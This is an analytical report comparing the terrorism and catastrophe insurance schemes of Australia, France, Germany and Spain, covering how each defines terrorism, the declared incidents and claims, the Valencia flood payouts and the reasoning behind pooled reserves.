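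In all four countries, whether an attack counts as terrorism depends on what the attackers wanted, though the Spanish and French definitions are somewhat wider. Suppose a gang bombs several supermarkets and demands €10 million from the chain to stop. The bombings wouldn't count as terrorism in Germany or Australia, because the gang wants money. A Spanish or French court could decide that the gang meant to terrorise shoppers and that this made the bombings terrorism, or it could treat them as ordinary extortion.

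### Who decides

Under the Act, in the version on the Federal Register of Legislation, a minister who is satisfied that a terrorist act has happened in Australia must declare it a terrorist incident. The minister must first consult the minister responsible for ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. Acts of war don't qualify, and a threat alone qualifies only if it cost somebody money. Nobody can revoke a declaration, so policyholders keep their cover even if investigators later change their minds about the motive.

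A declaration removes the terrorism exclusion from a policy but does not otherwise extend the cover. A café without business interruption insurance, for example, still gets nothing for the days it has to close.

Without a declaration, the exclusion stays in force. Lloyd's Market Association's *Australia Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance Act 2003 Notice* (2025), the standard notice for policies from the Lloyd's of London market, tells customers this. A business could receive no payout if its insurer classed an attack as terrorism and the minister didn't. The insurer might have to defend its decision in court, but the exclusion in its policy may well be wider than the definition the minister uses.

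France requires no declaration, and the cover applies to any event that meets the Criminal Code's definition of terrorism, although WTW adds that the state must agree above a certain level of loss, which it doesn't specify. French policyholders are also better off while the motive is in doubt, because one insurer covers both fire and terrorism. That insurer owes much the same amount either way, unless the policyholder has accepted a lower limit for terrorism. The insurer and GAREAT can settle later whether GAREAT reimburses the claim.

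German owners usually have two insurers for the same building. When a bomb damages a factory, Extremus pays if the bombers were extremists, and the ordinary property insurer probably pays if they were extortionists. Each insurer therefore has a reason to wait for the police to establish the motive before paying. Spanish owners also have two insurers, a private one and the Consorcio, but the Consorcio covers riots and rebellions as well as terrorism. It doesn't have to decide whether a mob was rioting or carrying out a terrorist attack, though it still has to distinguish both from ordinary crime.

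### Martin Place, Bondi Beach and Perth

The first of Australia's three declared incidents was a siege on 15 December 2014, when a gunman took hostages in a café in Martin Place, central Sydney. Insurers paid the claims out of their own retentions.

The day after the mass shooting at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025, and before any declaration, ARPC issued an *Incident Notification* (2025) asking insurers to report possible losses. Treasurer Jim Chalmers signed the Australian Government's *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance (Declared Terrorist Incident—Bondi Beach) Declaration 2025* (2025) on 16 December. The Australian Treasury (2025) explained that day that the declaration applied to claims for commercial property damage, lost business and public liability. Insurance Business reported that the reduction percentage was zero, so no claims were cut.

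The insured losses were small, and ARPC's pool paid nothing. By July 2026 there had been 38 claims costing A$570,542, or about A$15,000 each, according to the Insurance Council of Australia's *Insurance Catastrophe Resilience Report 2025–26* (2026). About three-quarters came from commercial policies, and insurers had finalised almost 80 percent of the claims within six months.

The third declaration took much longer. Someone tried to bomb a crowd in central Perth on 26 January 2026, and ARPC announced the declaration nearly eight weeks later, on 20 March. The delay did no harm, because ARPC reported no damage or injuries and expected no insured losses (*Perth CBD incident on 26 January 2026*, 2026). But if the bomb had wrecked a hotel, its owner would not have known during that time whether the insurer had to pay.

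### Attacks by foreign states

Australia extended its scheme to cover state-sponsored terrorism in November 2025. That August, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced that Iran's government was behind at least two attacks on Australia's Jewish community in 2024. The head of ASIO said Iran's Revolutionary Guard had used "a complex web of proxies" to hide its role. One of the attacks, on the Sydney kosher restaurant Lewis' Continental Kitchen, took place in October 2024, ten months before the government publicly blamed Iran.

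The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (State Sponsors of Terrorism) Act 2025* (2025) added "state terrorist acts" to the insurance scheme's definition of terrorism from 8 November. These acts must meet the same three-part test as other terrorism, and the government must have listed the foreign body responsible as a state sponsor of terrorism. Before a body is listed, the minister in charge of the federal police needs reasonable grounds to believe that it took part in or advocated a terrorist act aimed at Australia, and the foreign minister must agree in writing. An attack by a state that Australia hasn't listed would have to qualify under the older definition.

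The extension may change less than it seems, because the older definition depended on what attackers did and intended, and people working for a government could presumably meet it. Asia Insurance Review's *Australian government updates terrorism insurance framework* (2025) describes the amendment as clarifying ARPC's ability to respond. The amendment probably helps most when a foreign agency hires local criminals. An arsonist who burns down a restaurant for A$10,000 may care only about the money, while the agency paying for the fire has a political purpose. If the agency counts as having taken part in the attack, the minister can consider its purpose as well as the arsonist's.

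The scheme doesn't cover war. Acts that are part of an international armed conflict can't be state terrorist acts, and the Insurance Council of Australia notes that all general insurance policies exclude war. A minister's declaration doesn't override those exclusions. If the same foreign saboteurs blew up one Australian port in March and another in May, and war broke out in April, the first port's owner could have a valid claim but the second's probably wouldn't. Israel's public compensation fund avoids this problem because it covers both acts of war and violence connected with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

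### What each scheme covers

The table shows which losses and causes each scheme covers once an event counts as terrorism. It draws on WTW's survey for 2026 and, for Australia, on the Act.

| Loss or cause | GAREAT | Extremus | The Consorcio | ARPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business interruption after damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business interruption without damage | No | Yes, with lower limits | Only if the event caused damage | Loss of use, if the policy covers it |
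| Liability | No | No | No | As owner or occupier of property |
| Bodily injury | No, the FGTI pays | No | Yes, with a life or accident policy | Only through liability cover |
| Cyber causes | Yes, for physical damage | Yes, mainly for physical damage | Yes, for physical damage | Not a listed cover |
| Chemical and biological causes | Yes | Not a listed cover | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear causes | Yes | Not a listed cover | Yes | No |

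GAREAT doesn't cover injuries because France has a separate public fund for victims of terrorism, the Fonds de Garantie des Victimes (FGTI). According to Satec, the fund compensates anyone physically injured in an attack on French territory, whatever their citizenship. It paid the victims of the attacks in Paris and Nice, which killed and injured many people but caused no major property losses for GAREAT. Even a tourist with no insurance can claim from the FGTI. In Spain, the Consorcio pays for injuries only if the victim has a suitable policy, but it then covers that person anywhere in the world.

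Extremus has the narrowest range of customers. Until the end of 2025, a company needed at least €25 million of combined cover for property and business interruption. On 1 January 2026 the minimum for new business rose to €50 million, and new customers below it have to go to an ordinary insurer. Extremus also doesn't cover shootings, because they usually do little damage to property, so an attack like the one at Bondi would be a matter for other German insurers.

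Only Australia's scheme covers liability, and only that of a property's owner or occupier. If people injured in a bombed shopping centre sued its owner over poor security, the owner's insurer could recover part of the cost from ARPC. The scheme's regulations exclude professional liability, so if the injured also sued the firm that designed the alarm system, the firm's insurer could not recover its costs. Mondaq's *Insurance cover for terrorism related losses* lists product liability, life, car and home insurance among the other exclusions.

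GAREAT, Extremus and the Consorcio can all cover a cyber attack that destroys property. If political extremists hacked into a steelworks and made a furnace explode, the owner could claim for the furnace and the lost production. But if they wiped the files of a thousand companies without causing physical damage, the schemes would pay little or nothing. Extremus covers non-physical cyber losses only alongside physical damage, and up to a lower limit. WTW lists cyber liability among GAREAT's covers, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the scheme excludes liability.

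Australia's definition of terrorism includes seriously disrupting a telecommunications or financial system, so a minister might have to declare an attack that damaged only data a terrorist incident. The declaration would do little for the victims, because the scheme covers property, loss of its use, and the liability of owners and occupiers. An exclusion for computer attacks in a company's property policy would probably still apply, because the Act overrides exclusions for terrorism, for acts substantially similar to it, and for chemical or biological harm, but doesn't mention computers.

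**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks** can be very expensive even when they break nothing. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and cleaning one Senate office building and one postal facility cost more than $1 billion, according to WTW. The owners of a contaminated newspaper building sold it for $40,000 rather than clean it.

France and Spain cover all four causes, although CCR's unlimited guarantee excludes the cost of decontaminating soil and rubble. Australia covers chemical and biological attacks but excludes losses from the hazardous properties of nuclear material. After a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, Australian insurers would probably have to pay for the blast damage but not for the contamination, which could easily cost more. WTW lists none of the four among Extremus's main covers.

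### The attacks on Berlin's power supply

Extremus received a claim within days after arsonists cut off part of Berlin's electricity in January 2026 (Gröger 2026, *Berliner Stromausfall beschäftigt Extremus*). The motive seems not to have been the main obstacle to a claim, since Stapf regards both this attack and the one in September 2025 as left-wing extremism. But most of the businesses that lost power had no damage to their own property.

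Extremus covers income lost when an outside utility fails, but up to a much lower limit than for damage. Stapf said Extremus customers' losses from an attack on Berlin's power supply were all smaller than their deductibles. A factory with a €1 million deductible, for example, would receive nothing if it lost €200,000 a day for four days.

The same factory's lost income would not be covered in France or Spain either. GAREAT covers lost income only if it results from insured damage, and the Consorcio specifically excludes losses from a cut in the outside electricity supply. In Australia, the owner would need a policy that covered being unable to use the property.

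The exception for protest might also apply to an Australian owner's loss. Activists who burned power cables could say they were protesting against the energy industry and never meant to endanger anyone. If the minister believed them, the fire wouldn't be a terrorist act, however much it cost. The minister would probably doubt this if they had cut off power to homes in midwinter, but might believe it if they had cut off only a factory.

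### The Dortmund bombing

On 11 April 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund as it set off for a match against Monaco. They injured one player, Marc Bartra. The match took place a day late so that police could search the stadium for more explosives.

The attack on the Dortmund team bus at first looked like terrorism. By the following day, police had two Islamist suspects, one of them in detention, and spoke of a possible "terrorist link", according to The Local's *Islamist detained after attack against Dortmund team bus* (2017). It later emerged that the bomber had bought put options on the club's shares, which would gain value if the share price fell. Federal prosecutors decided that the motive was purely financial and left the case to the Dortmund authorities, according to Bleacher Report's *Borussia Dortmund bus attack had no terrorist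 motive according to prosecutors*.

Extremus still paid €680,000 for ticket refunds, catering, staff and public transport. It insured neither the bus nor the players, but its stadium policy covered terrorist threats. Stapf told WTW that the policy was correctly triggered at the time of the decision to postpone the match.

Paying regardless of the bomber's real motive seems the right way to insure against threats. If payment had depended on the motive, the club would have had to decide whether to postpone without knowing whether it was insured, and would have had a financial reason to let 60,000 people into a stadium that might contain a bomb.

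Insurance against damage doesn't usually work like this. If the bombs had wrecked the team's hotel and Extremus had insured it, the claim would have seemed to fall to Extremus for the first few days, and to the ordinary property insurer after the police found the put options. In Australia, a minister who had declared the bombing a terrorist incident within two days, as happened after Bondi, couldn't have withdrawn the declaration. Insurers would have paid for some damage wrongly classed as terrorism, but the hotel would have had its money, which is clearly better for its owner and staff.

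### Motive or event

Investigators may need much longer to identify an attacker than they did in Dortmund. The 2001 anthrax letters contained Islamist rhetoric, and many people suspected al-Qaeda. The US Department of Justice closed the case only in 2010, when it attributed the letters to a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory. States are especially hard to identify because, as Stapf points out, they rarely admit to an attack. A state may also disguise sabotage as an accident, and an apparent accident is unlikely to frighten the public enough to meet the German definition.

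A scheme can avoid these problems by paying for a kind of event, whatever its cause. ARPC's cyclone pool works this way. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology tells ARPC when a cyclone begins and ends, and a formal declaration fixes the period in which losses count. Owners may still dispute whether the water came in before or after the deadline, but settling that doesn't require a criminal investigation.

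Schemes define terrorism by motive mainly because private insurers do. After 2001 the private market lacked terrorism cover, but insurers went on covering ordinary arson and industrial accidents. A scheme that paid for every fire and explosion would take over business that the private market handles well, and would have to charge much more. There is also a moral argument that the public owes more to the victims of an attack on the whole country than to the victims of a bomber who wanted to make money on shares, though the owner of a hotel ruined by such a bomber is unlikely to find it convincing.

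A high threshold would avoid most of the extra cost. A scheme could, for example, cover any explosion that caused more than €500 million of damage and leave smaller ones to ordinary insurers. The cause of the 2001 AZF explosion in Toulouse was unclear, so a scheme limited to terrorism would have had to wait for investigators to establish whether it was an attack. A scheme that covered all large explosions could have started paying at once. But the state would then also guarantee cover for some industrial accidents, and would need to charge chemical companies for it.

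## Spain's cover for many perils

Spain's Consorcio covers so many kinds of disaster, though not all, that the exact cause often matters little. Paying for them all from a single reserve can let the same money cover more losses, but one disaster can use up money that victims of another kind of disaster may need.

### From an open mandate to a fixed list

A decree of May 1944 created a fund for catastrophic damage to property. The law of December 1954 merged it with a fund for personal accidents and added farm, forest and livestock insurance. According to Soriano Clavero, the new Consorcio's mandate covered political violence, floods, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, hurricanes and any other extraordinary hazard that ordinary policies left out. A peril that nobody had imagined in 1954 could therefore have qualified.

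The early cover was limited. Under the 1956 rules, the Consorcio paid only 60 or 40 percent of a flood victim's assessed loss. It covered hail and snow only when the insurance authority declared them extraordinary.

In 1987 a fixed list of perils with technical definitions replaced the open mandate. Policyholders could be surer of what was covered, but they lost cover for rain, hail and snow. The surcharge also changed from a percentage of the private insurer's premium to a share of the sum insured, so the Consorcio's income would no longer fall when insurers cut their premiums to compete.

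Spain had to end the Consorcio's monopoly when it joined the European Community, and a 1990 law did so. The present statute and regulation date from 2004. The regulation, BOE's *Real Decreto 300/2004, de 20 de febrero* (2004), added cover for lost income, tornadoes and very strong winds. Later amendments extended the scheme to life insurance and, from July 2016, to every car with compulsory liability insurance.

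The statute makes it easier to remove perils than to add them. The government can reduce the Consorcio's role by decree as the private market develops, but extending the compulsory cover takes a law. The Consorcio can take on other risks more flexibly, by co-insuring or reinsuring them when the public interest calls for it and two-thirds of its board agree.

### What the Consorcio covers

| Kind of event | Perils |
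|---|---|
| Natural | Earthquakes, tsunamis, extraordinary floods, volcanic eruptions, tornadoes and other extreme storms, meteorites |
| Political or social | Terrorism, rebellion, sedition, riot, civil commotion |
| Official action | Damage by the armed forces or police in peacetime |

Which of two insurers pays often depends on the definitions. The Consorcio pays when a river overflows into a living room, but not when rain comes in through the roof. If a gust of 115 km/h takes off a roof, the claim goes to the private insurer, while above 120 km/h it goes to the Consorcio. The state weather agency helps draw the boundary of the affected area, and under the regulation it should avoid leaving out isolated spots where there is reasonable doubt.

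The regulation defines terrorism more loosely than Spain's Criminal Code does. Its definition covers any violent act meant to destabilise the political system or cause fear and insecurity in the surrounding society. If a gang bombed supermarkets to extort money, the attacks might meet this definition even if a criminal court didn't convict the gang of terrorism.

The Consorcio does not cover damage from armed conflict, even if war has not been declared, or from poor maintenance. It covers landslides only when the rain that caused them also floods the area at the same time. It covers lost income only if the business's own property is damaged, but it counts the destruction of the road leading to the business as such damage.

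The statute also excludes losses from nuclear energy. This is hard to reconcile with WTW's survey, which lists nuclear and radiological terrorism among the risks the Consorcio covers. The owner of an office block contaminated by a dirty bomb could face a dispute over whether the loss is covered.

A new policy doesn't cover natural disasters in its first seven days. Without this delay, people could wait to insure a house until a storm was forecast. The delay doesn't apply to terrorism, which ordinary buyers can't foresee, or to a policy that replaces another without a gap.

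The most worrying exclusion is for any event so large and serious that the government classifies it as a "national catastrophe or calamity". The BOE text of the statute gives the Consorcio's debts the same state guarantee as the Treasury's own, with no ceiling. But a government facing a disaster bigger than the reserve could in theory use the exclusion to cancel the cover. This would probably be politically impossible, since the victims would have paid for their insurance, and the government didn't do it after the Valencia floods. Still, Spain's guarantee is less certain than it looks, because the statute doesn't say how large an event must be for the exclusion to apply.

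### Two contracts in one policy

The private policy and the Consorcio's clause appear in the same document but are separate contracts. The insurance regulator approves the clause's wording. After a flood, the Consorcio assesses the damage itself and doesn't have to accept the private insurer's valuation.

The Consorcio owes policyholders directly, so its extraordinary cover isn't affected if a private insurer goes bankrupt. It also covers customers who bought extraordinary cover from a private insurer that then fails. Customers with private cover therefore get something for the surcharge they still have to pay, though probably not much.

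Under BOE's *Resolución de 28 de marzo de 2018* (2018), the private insurer keeps 5 percent, or 70 cents, of the €14 surcharge on a home insured for €200,000, and the Consorcio gets the other €13.30. Insurers hand over the surcharges every month, and the rules in BOE (2004) gave them until the end of the following calendar month. If the customer pays in instalments, the insurer can pass on the surcharge in instalments too, according to BOE (2018).

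An insurer that pays the Consorcio late loses its 5 percent and owes interest, and the Consorcio can recover the money through the procedure the state uses for unpaid public debts. Collecting through insurers saves the Consorcio from billing tens of millions of policyholders itself.

### Why combining perils can save capital

The statute requires the Consorcio to keep one equalisation reserve for all its covers except farm insurance, so surcharges on cars can pay for a bombed factory. The Consorcio also always covers all the perils together, according to slides from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, so people on high ground can't drop the flood cover and keep the rest.

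A joint reserve can be smaller than several separate ones because disasters of different kinds seldom strike in the same year. Suppose a scheme covers n perils, each with the same average yearly loss and the same standard deviation σ, which measures how far a year's losses typically stray from the average. The correlation ρ between any two perils is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average loss per peril then has a standard deviation of:

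σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

This formula comes from the variance of the total loss, which is nσ² for the perils themselves plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the correlation between them. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation in the formula.

In the next table, σ is €1 billion. Premiums cover each scheme's average annual losses, and its reserve equals two standard deviations of its total losses.

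| Perils | Correlation | Standard deviation per peril | One joint reserve | Separate reserves, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 0.5 | €1bn | €2bn | €2bn |
| 5 | 0 | €0.45bn | €4.5bn | €10bn |
| 5 | 0.5 | €0.77bn | €7.7bn | €10bn |

Combining five unrelated perils saves €5.5 billion of reserves. If the perils have a correlation of 0.5, combining them saves only €2.3 billion, and adding more hardly helps, since even 100 perils would leave a standard deviation of €0.71 billion per peril. Combining perils also doesn't reduce average annual claims, so policyholders still have to pay for those in full.

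Over thirty years, floods caused 67 percent of the Consorcio's losses, windstorms 17 percent, other natural disasters about 10 percent and human-made events 5 percent, according to UNFCCC. If the four groups were unrelated and each group's losses varied in proportion to its share of the total, a joint reserve would need to be about 71 percent as large as four separate reserves combined. It would need to be 50 percent as large if the groups were equal in size. The 71 percent is only a rough guide, because earthquakes cause small losses in most years but could cause enormous losses in a single year.

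Some of the perils also tend to occur together. One storm often brings both flood and wind, as in October 2023, when floods and two windstorms, Aline and Bernard, led to 63,263 claims. Terrorism probably has very little to do with the weather, so adding it to flood cover spreads the risk better than adding wind does.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows σ for rare disasters. Until 2024, the Consorcio's costliest flood since at least 1971 was the 1983 Basque Country flood, which cost €1.0 billion in 2024 euros. The Valencia floods cost nearly five times as much. They cost 56 percent more than the ten largest earlier floods combined, according to Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros' *Comparison between the October 2024 Valencia Floods and the Main Flood Events*. Anyone who had calculated σ from the earlier floods would have made the reserve far too small. Fortunately, the Consorcio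 had aimed to hold enough for disasters that come once in 200 years.

### The Valencia floods

On 29 October 2024, a slow-moving storm dropped more than 770 litres of rain per square metre on part of the Valencia region in 24 hours. The floods killed 238 people, 230 of them in the region, as the Consorcio's director general, Flavia Rodríguez-Ponga, records in Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros' *The October 2024 Floods* (2025). The Consorcio accepted 209,470 claims:

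| Property | Claims | Cost | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 132,357 | €1.20bn | €9,069 |
| Homes | 59,252 | €1.07bn | €18,045 |
| Shops and other commercial property | 12,623 | €1.32bn | €104,692 |
| Industrial property | 4,197 | €1.26bn | €299,391 |
| Other | 1,041 | €0.12bn | – |
| Total | 209,470 | €4.96bn | €23,698 |

Shops and factories made 8 percent of the claims but accounted for 52 percent of the cost. Nearly two-thirds of the claims were for vehicles. Before the 2016 change, an owner with only liability insurance would have received nothing for a flooded car.

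WTW puts the cost of the floods at about a third of the Consorcio's reserve, but the true share was probably higher. Adding the €4.96 billion cost to the €7.1 billion left in October 2025 gives a reserve of about €12 billion before the floods, which makes the share 41 percent. UNED's figure of €9 billion at the end of 2020 also fits €12 billion better than the €15 billion implied by WTW's fraction.

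A week after the flood, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said that the Consorcio's first estimate of the cost was €3.5 billion and that payments for vehicles would begin the next day, El Cronista reported. The estimate was nearly €1.5 billion too low. A scheme that had to borrow based on that estimate would have run short of money.

| Date | Share of claims handled | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2025 | 50% | – |
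| Early March 2025 | 75% | About €2.6bn |
| Mid-April 2025 | 90% | – |
| 24 October 2025 | 98% | €3.76bn |
| 24 August 2026 | 99.6% | €4.58bn |

The figures for October 2025 and August 2026 come from La Moncloa (2025) and La Moncloa (2026), updates from the Spanish prime minister's office. The March payments come from Villamayor Pozo, in *The 2024 Valencia Floods*. Payments lagged behind the number of claims because large business claims took the longest to assess. When the Consorcio had paid 80 percent of the money, the remaining 20 percent was for 4 percent of the claims.

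This was fast for a disaster of that size, but a claim counted as "handled" was not necessarily paid. By November 2025 people had registered 250,663 claims, of which the Consorcio had rejected or cancelled about 41,000, including duplicates. The Consorcio and the government produced nearly all of these figures, which are better evidence of how quickly claims moved than of whether claimants got a fair amount.

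The Consorcio couldn't have worked this fast alone, because it had only 292 people to handle claims when the flood came. Two weeks later, the economy ministry signed an agreement under which 38 private insurers assessed claims for the Consorcio. They handled 116,000, mostly for cars and homes, which left the Consorcio free to work on collapsed buildings and factories that had stopped running. Nearly 2,300 extra loss adjusters also helped, and they could write off a car from photographs.

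### Generous terms and uninsured losses

The authorities also made the terms more generous after the flood. They waived the 7 percent deductible for businesses with yearly turnover below €6 million. Owners of cars with only liability insurance got 20 percent more than the market value. The Consorcio also disregarded some underinsurance. Normally, if a home is worth €200,000 but is insured for €150,000, the owner gets three-quarters of any loss, so €8,000 of damage brings €6,000. After the flood, the owner got the full €8,000.

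The extra help went to people who had just lost nearly everything, but policyholders across Spain paid for it through the reserve, and the victims of the next flood will expect the same. Villamayor Pozo, the Consorcio's director of operations, argues that deductibles encourage owners to prevent damage. That incentive will weaken if owners expect the government to waive deductibles after every large disaster. The Consorcio could decide on such changes within days because it has no reinsurers, who might have refused to share the cost.

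Many losses fell outside the scheme. Only 75 percent of homes in the province had insurance, according to Mirenchu del Valle, president of the insurers' association UNESPA. Uninsured families had to rely on government aid. Villamayor Pozo says the region had more insurance than the national average, but *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover* puts the national figure for homes at about 80 percent. He adds that recovery was slower in rural areas, where fewer people had insurance.

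Much public infrastructure wasn't in the scheme either. By August 2026 the state had paid €1.75 billion to 78 municipalities to rebuild theirs, about 42 times what the Consorcio expected to pay for civil works. Taxpayers therefore still faced a large bill, despite a strong insurance scheme.

### Whether one disaster can use up another's money

The Consorcio met its costs without outside finance, and BOE's *Resolución de 30 de diciembre de 2025* (2025) kept the main rates of 2018 while adding a charge of 30 cents a year for light vehicles such as electric scooters. The Consorcio fairly presents this as evidence of its strength, but it also means the reserve will take a long time to recover. After the 2018 rate cut, surcharge income was about €640 million a year at 2017 levels. Even with no claims or expenses, the Consorcio would need nearly eight years of such income to replace what the flood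 cost. Its income has since grown, and the reserve earns investment returns, but it must also pay new claims.

Until the reserve recovers, less money is available to pay the victims of other disasters. If a terrorist attack cost the Consorcio €8 billion while the reserve stood at €7.1 billion, the state would have to pay the remaining €0.9 billion, whereas the reserve could have covered the whole amount before the flood.

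A separate terrorism reserve would avoid this problem, but it would probably be much smaller. If human-made events had received 5 percent of the €12 billion, in line with their share of past losses, their reserve would have been €600 million and the state would have had to provide €7.4 billion. Because terrorism is so unpredictable, a separate fund should hold more than past losses suggest. But even €3 billion, five times as much, is less than half of what the joint reserve still had after the worst flood in its history.

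Separate reserves make more sense if one peril is likely to drain the fund repeatedly. The Consorcio reinsures Agroseguro, a pool of 16 insurers that paid farmers about €60 million after the same storm. It already keeps this farm business in separate accounts, so a run of droughts can't use up the money for bombed or flooded buildings. If floods like Valencia's became common, the Consorcio could keep a minimum amount for other perils. The state would then have to help flood victims sooner, so the Consorcio would lose some of the benefit of a joint reserve.

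### Who subsidises whom

The single surcharge hides subsidies between places as well as between perils. An owner in a dry inland town may be paying mostly for floods on the coast. Seven of the ten largest earlier floods hit the Valencia region, and its policyholders have probably received far more than they paid.

The subsidy is deliberate. The 2004 regulation requires the rates to even out costs between kinds of property, regions and degrees of exposure. The rates now ignore location, but until the end of 1996, property near rivers, inlets or the sea carried an extra flood charge. The authorities could bring such a charge back without breaking up the joint reserve, because policyholders can share a reserve while paying different rates.

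The Consorcio could also keep its rates flat but make the subsidies visible by publishing what each area pays and receives over several decades. It could do this because it already publishes the Valencia claims by postcode, and insurers tell it the location and insured value of the properties they cover. The figures would work reasonably well for floods but show little about terrorism, because a city that had only ever paid in could receive far more than its share after a single large attack.

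### Australia's narrower step

Australia has put terrorism and cyclones under one institution, ARPC, but keeps them mostly separate. Since July 2022, ARPC has run a cyclone pool that reinsures home and small-business policies against cyclones and the flooding they cause, until 48 hours after the cyclone ends. The pool doesn't cover floods from other storms, so the risk of a flood like Valencia's would remain with private insurers.

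Insurers may choose whether to reinsure terrorism risk with ARPC, but they must reinsure the cyclone risk that its cyclone pool covers. Large insurers had until the end of 2023 to join the cyclone pool, and smaller ones had until the end of 2024. Compulsory participation stops insurers from passing on only their most exposed houses. It also makes cover easier to find, though homeowners can still go without insurance.

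Each pool has its own premiums and its own state guarantee, so a cyclone can't use up the A$10 billion that the government has promised for terrorism. ARPC's own money is less well protected, as the cyclone pool's deficit after Cyclone Alfred showed. Australia therefore has some of Spain's problem, that one peril can drain money needed for another. It also spreads risk less well than Spain, because ARPC covers only two perils and cyclones have cost it far more than terrorism.

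### Germany's debate

Germany has been debating a public-private scheme for natural disasters since the floods of July 2021, which killed more than 180 people there. Only about half of German homes had flood insurance at the time, and the federal and state governments set up a €30 billion reconstruction fund. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to add natural-disaster cover, backed by state reinsurance, to all new and existing home insurance policies. It did not settle whether owners could opt out.

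An opt-out would let people who live on hills decline cover, but it could lead to adverse selection. Insurers could prevent that by charging by location, but some families by rivers might then struggle to pay. Spain's automatic cover and flat rate avoid both problems. The German plans concern homes, whereas Extremus insures large companies against terrorism, so Germany would probably end up with two schemes and no shared reserve.

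## What the schemes have paid and how they have been judged

GAREAT, Extremus and ARPC have paid very little in terrorism claims, and no claim has been large enough to reach their reinsurers. The Consorcio has paid much more, over a much longer period. The totals come from WTW, which gives the Spanish total in US dollars.

| Scheme | Period | Terrorism claims | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
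| GAREAT | Since 2002 | €35.2m | €1.5m |
| Extremus | Since 2002 | About €0.7m | €30,000 |
| ARPC | Since 2003 | None | None |
| The Consorcio | 1971–2024 | $752m | $14m |

GAREAT's total includes reserves for claims it hasn't finished paying. Of that total, €32.6 million comes from its large-risks section and €2.7 million from its section for smaller properties. No terrorism loss in either section has reached CCR. WTW's survey gives the Extremus figures in dollars, but Stapf says the largest payment, for the Dortmund match, was €680,000, so the total is presumably in euros too. The rest of the total is consistent with a minor loss from a threat at a shopping mall in the same year.

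The totals understate the damage terrorists have done, because policyholders and insurers bear many of the smaller losses themselves. Extremus received claims after the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market, but they all fell within its customers' deductibles. French insurers cede so few of their smaller properties to GAREAT that many small bombings probably never appear in its figures.

### The Madrid attacks

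The Consorcio's largest terrorism loss was the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, which cost it $63 million. Most of that was for personal injury, since the trains were uninsured. Its largest property loss from terrorism was $61 million, after the Basque separatist group ETA bombed a car park at Madrid airport in December 2006.

Together, the two attacks account for about a sixth of the $752 million. The rest went to claims from smaller attacks, many of them presumably part of ETA's long campaign. Terrorism made up 3.3 percent of the $22.63 billion that the Consorcio paid for all perils between 1971 and 2024. The Valencia floods cost it more than seven times as much as terrorism did over those five decades.

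Even the airport bombing would have put little strain on the other schemes, and none of the three governments would have paid anything. The bombing cost about €54 million, or A$95 million, at 2025 exchange rates. Under the schemes' 2026 terms, and if the policyholder's deductible is ignored, GAREAT's members would have paid the whole amount. Extremus would have paid €30 million and its reinsurers €24 million. In Australia, an insurer with the maximum retention would have paid A$12.5 million, and ARPC would have paid the rest from its own assets.

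### What so few claims can show

The schemes' clearest success is that terrorism cover has stayed on sale for more than twenty years. *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (Schernberg, 2026) reports that reviews of the Australian, British and American schemes have consistently credited them with preventing market failure. It was published by the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. The cover is useful even if nobody claims on it. For example, a bank that requires terrorism cover before it lends can lend as soon as the policy starts.

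The amount of cover that would exist without the schemes is harder to estimate. Private insurers have regained some of their willingness to cover terrorism since 2001, and Extremus now leaves new policies under €50 million to them. But the largest risks have had state support throughout, so there is no direct evidence of how much private insurers would cover without it.

There is almost no evidence on whether the upper layers would pay promptly, though one small French claim isn't encouraging. Explosives destroyed a villa in Corsica in October 2023, at a cost to GAREAT of about €1.2 million. GAREAT still listed 29 percent of that as unpaid when WTW published its survey in March 2026. The owner may have received the money long before then, because the ordinary insurer pays first, but a claim on dozens of reinsurers after a major attack would be far more complicated.

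Schernberg notes that the French state has paid under its guarantee to CCR once, after the storms Lothar and Martin in 1999. This is some evidence that the state would also pay after a terrorist attack, although a storm, unlike an attack, doesn't raise the question of who caused the damage and why.

Nor can the claims show whether the prices were right. GAREAT, Extremus and ARPC have together operated for about 70 years without a loss that reached their reinsurers. Suppose that all three face the same risk and that attacks in the three countries are independent. The chance of such a clean record would then be as follows:

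| Average time between such losses in each country | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 5% |
| 100 years | 50% |
| 300 years | 79% |

The combined record is three times as long as ARPC's alone, but it still can't show which of the last two rates is more accurate.

A single attack can also account for most of what a scheme has paid. India's terrorism pool, which Indian insurers set up in 2002, has paid 4.8 billion rupees in total, including 3.76 billion for the 2008 attack on the Taj Mahal Hotel in Mumbai.

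Britain's Pool Re has had a more serious test than GAREAT, Extremus or ARPC. It paid £262 million for the IRA's bombing of Bishopsgate, in the City of London, in 1993, the year it was set up. Its lifetime claims come to about £1.9 billion after adjusting for building costs, and it has never had to call on the British government. So a terrorism scheme can cover the claims from large bombings without using its state guarantee. Pool Re's experience doesn't show how quickly a government would pay if a scheme needed its guarantee.

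### Germany's review of Extremus

Because there have been so few claims, governments have had to judge their schemes mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. In 2022, the German finance ministry and its outside advisers began a review that compared Extremus with a state-owned reinsurer, compulsory cover and state payments after an attack.

A state-owned reinsurer would have moved Germany closer to Australia's system. Ordinary insurers could have sold terrorism cover and passed the risk to the reinsurer, which could have built a reserve from its surplus in years with few claims. But the state would have been more exposed to losses until the reserve had grown, unless the reinsurer bought as much private reinsurance as Extremus does.

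Making the cover compulsory would have solved Extremus's problem of weak demand, but it would have forced many companies to buy cover they had decided they didn't need.

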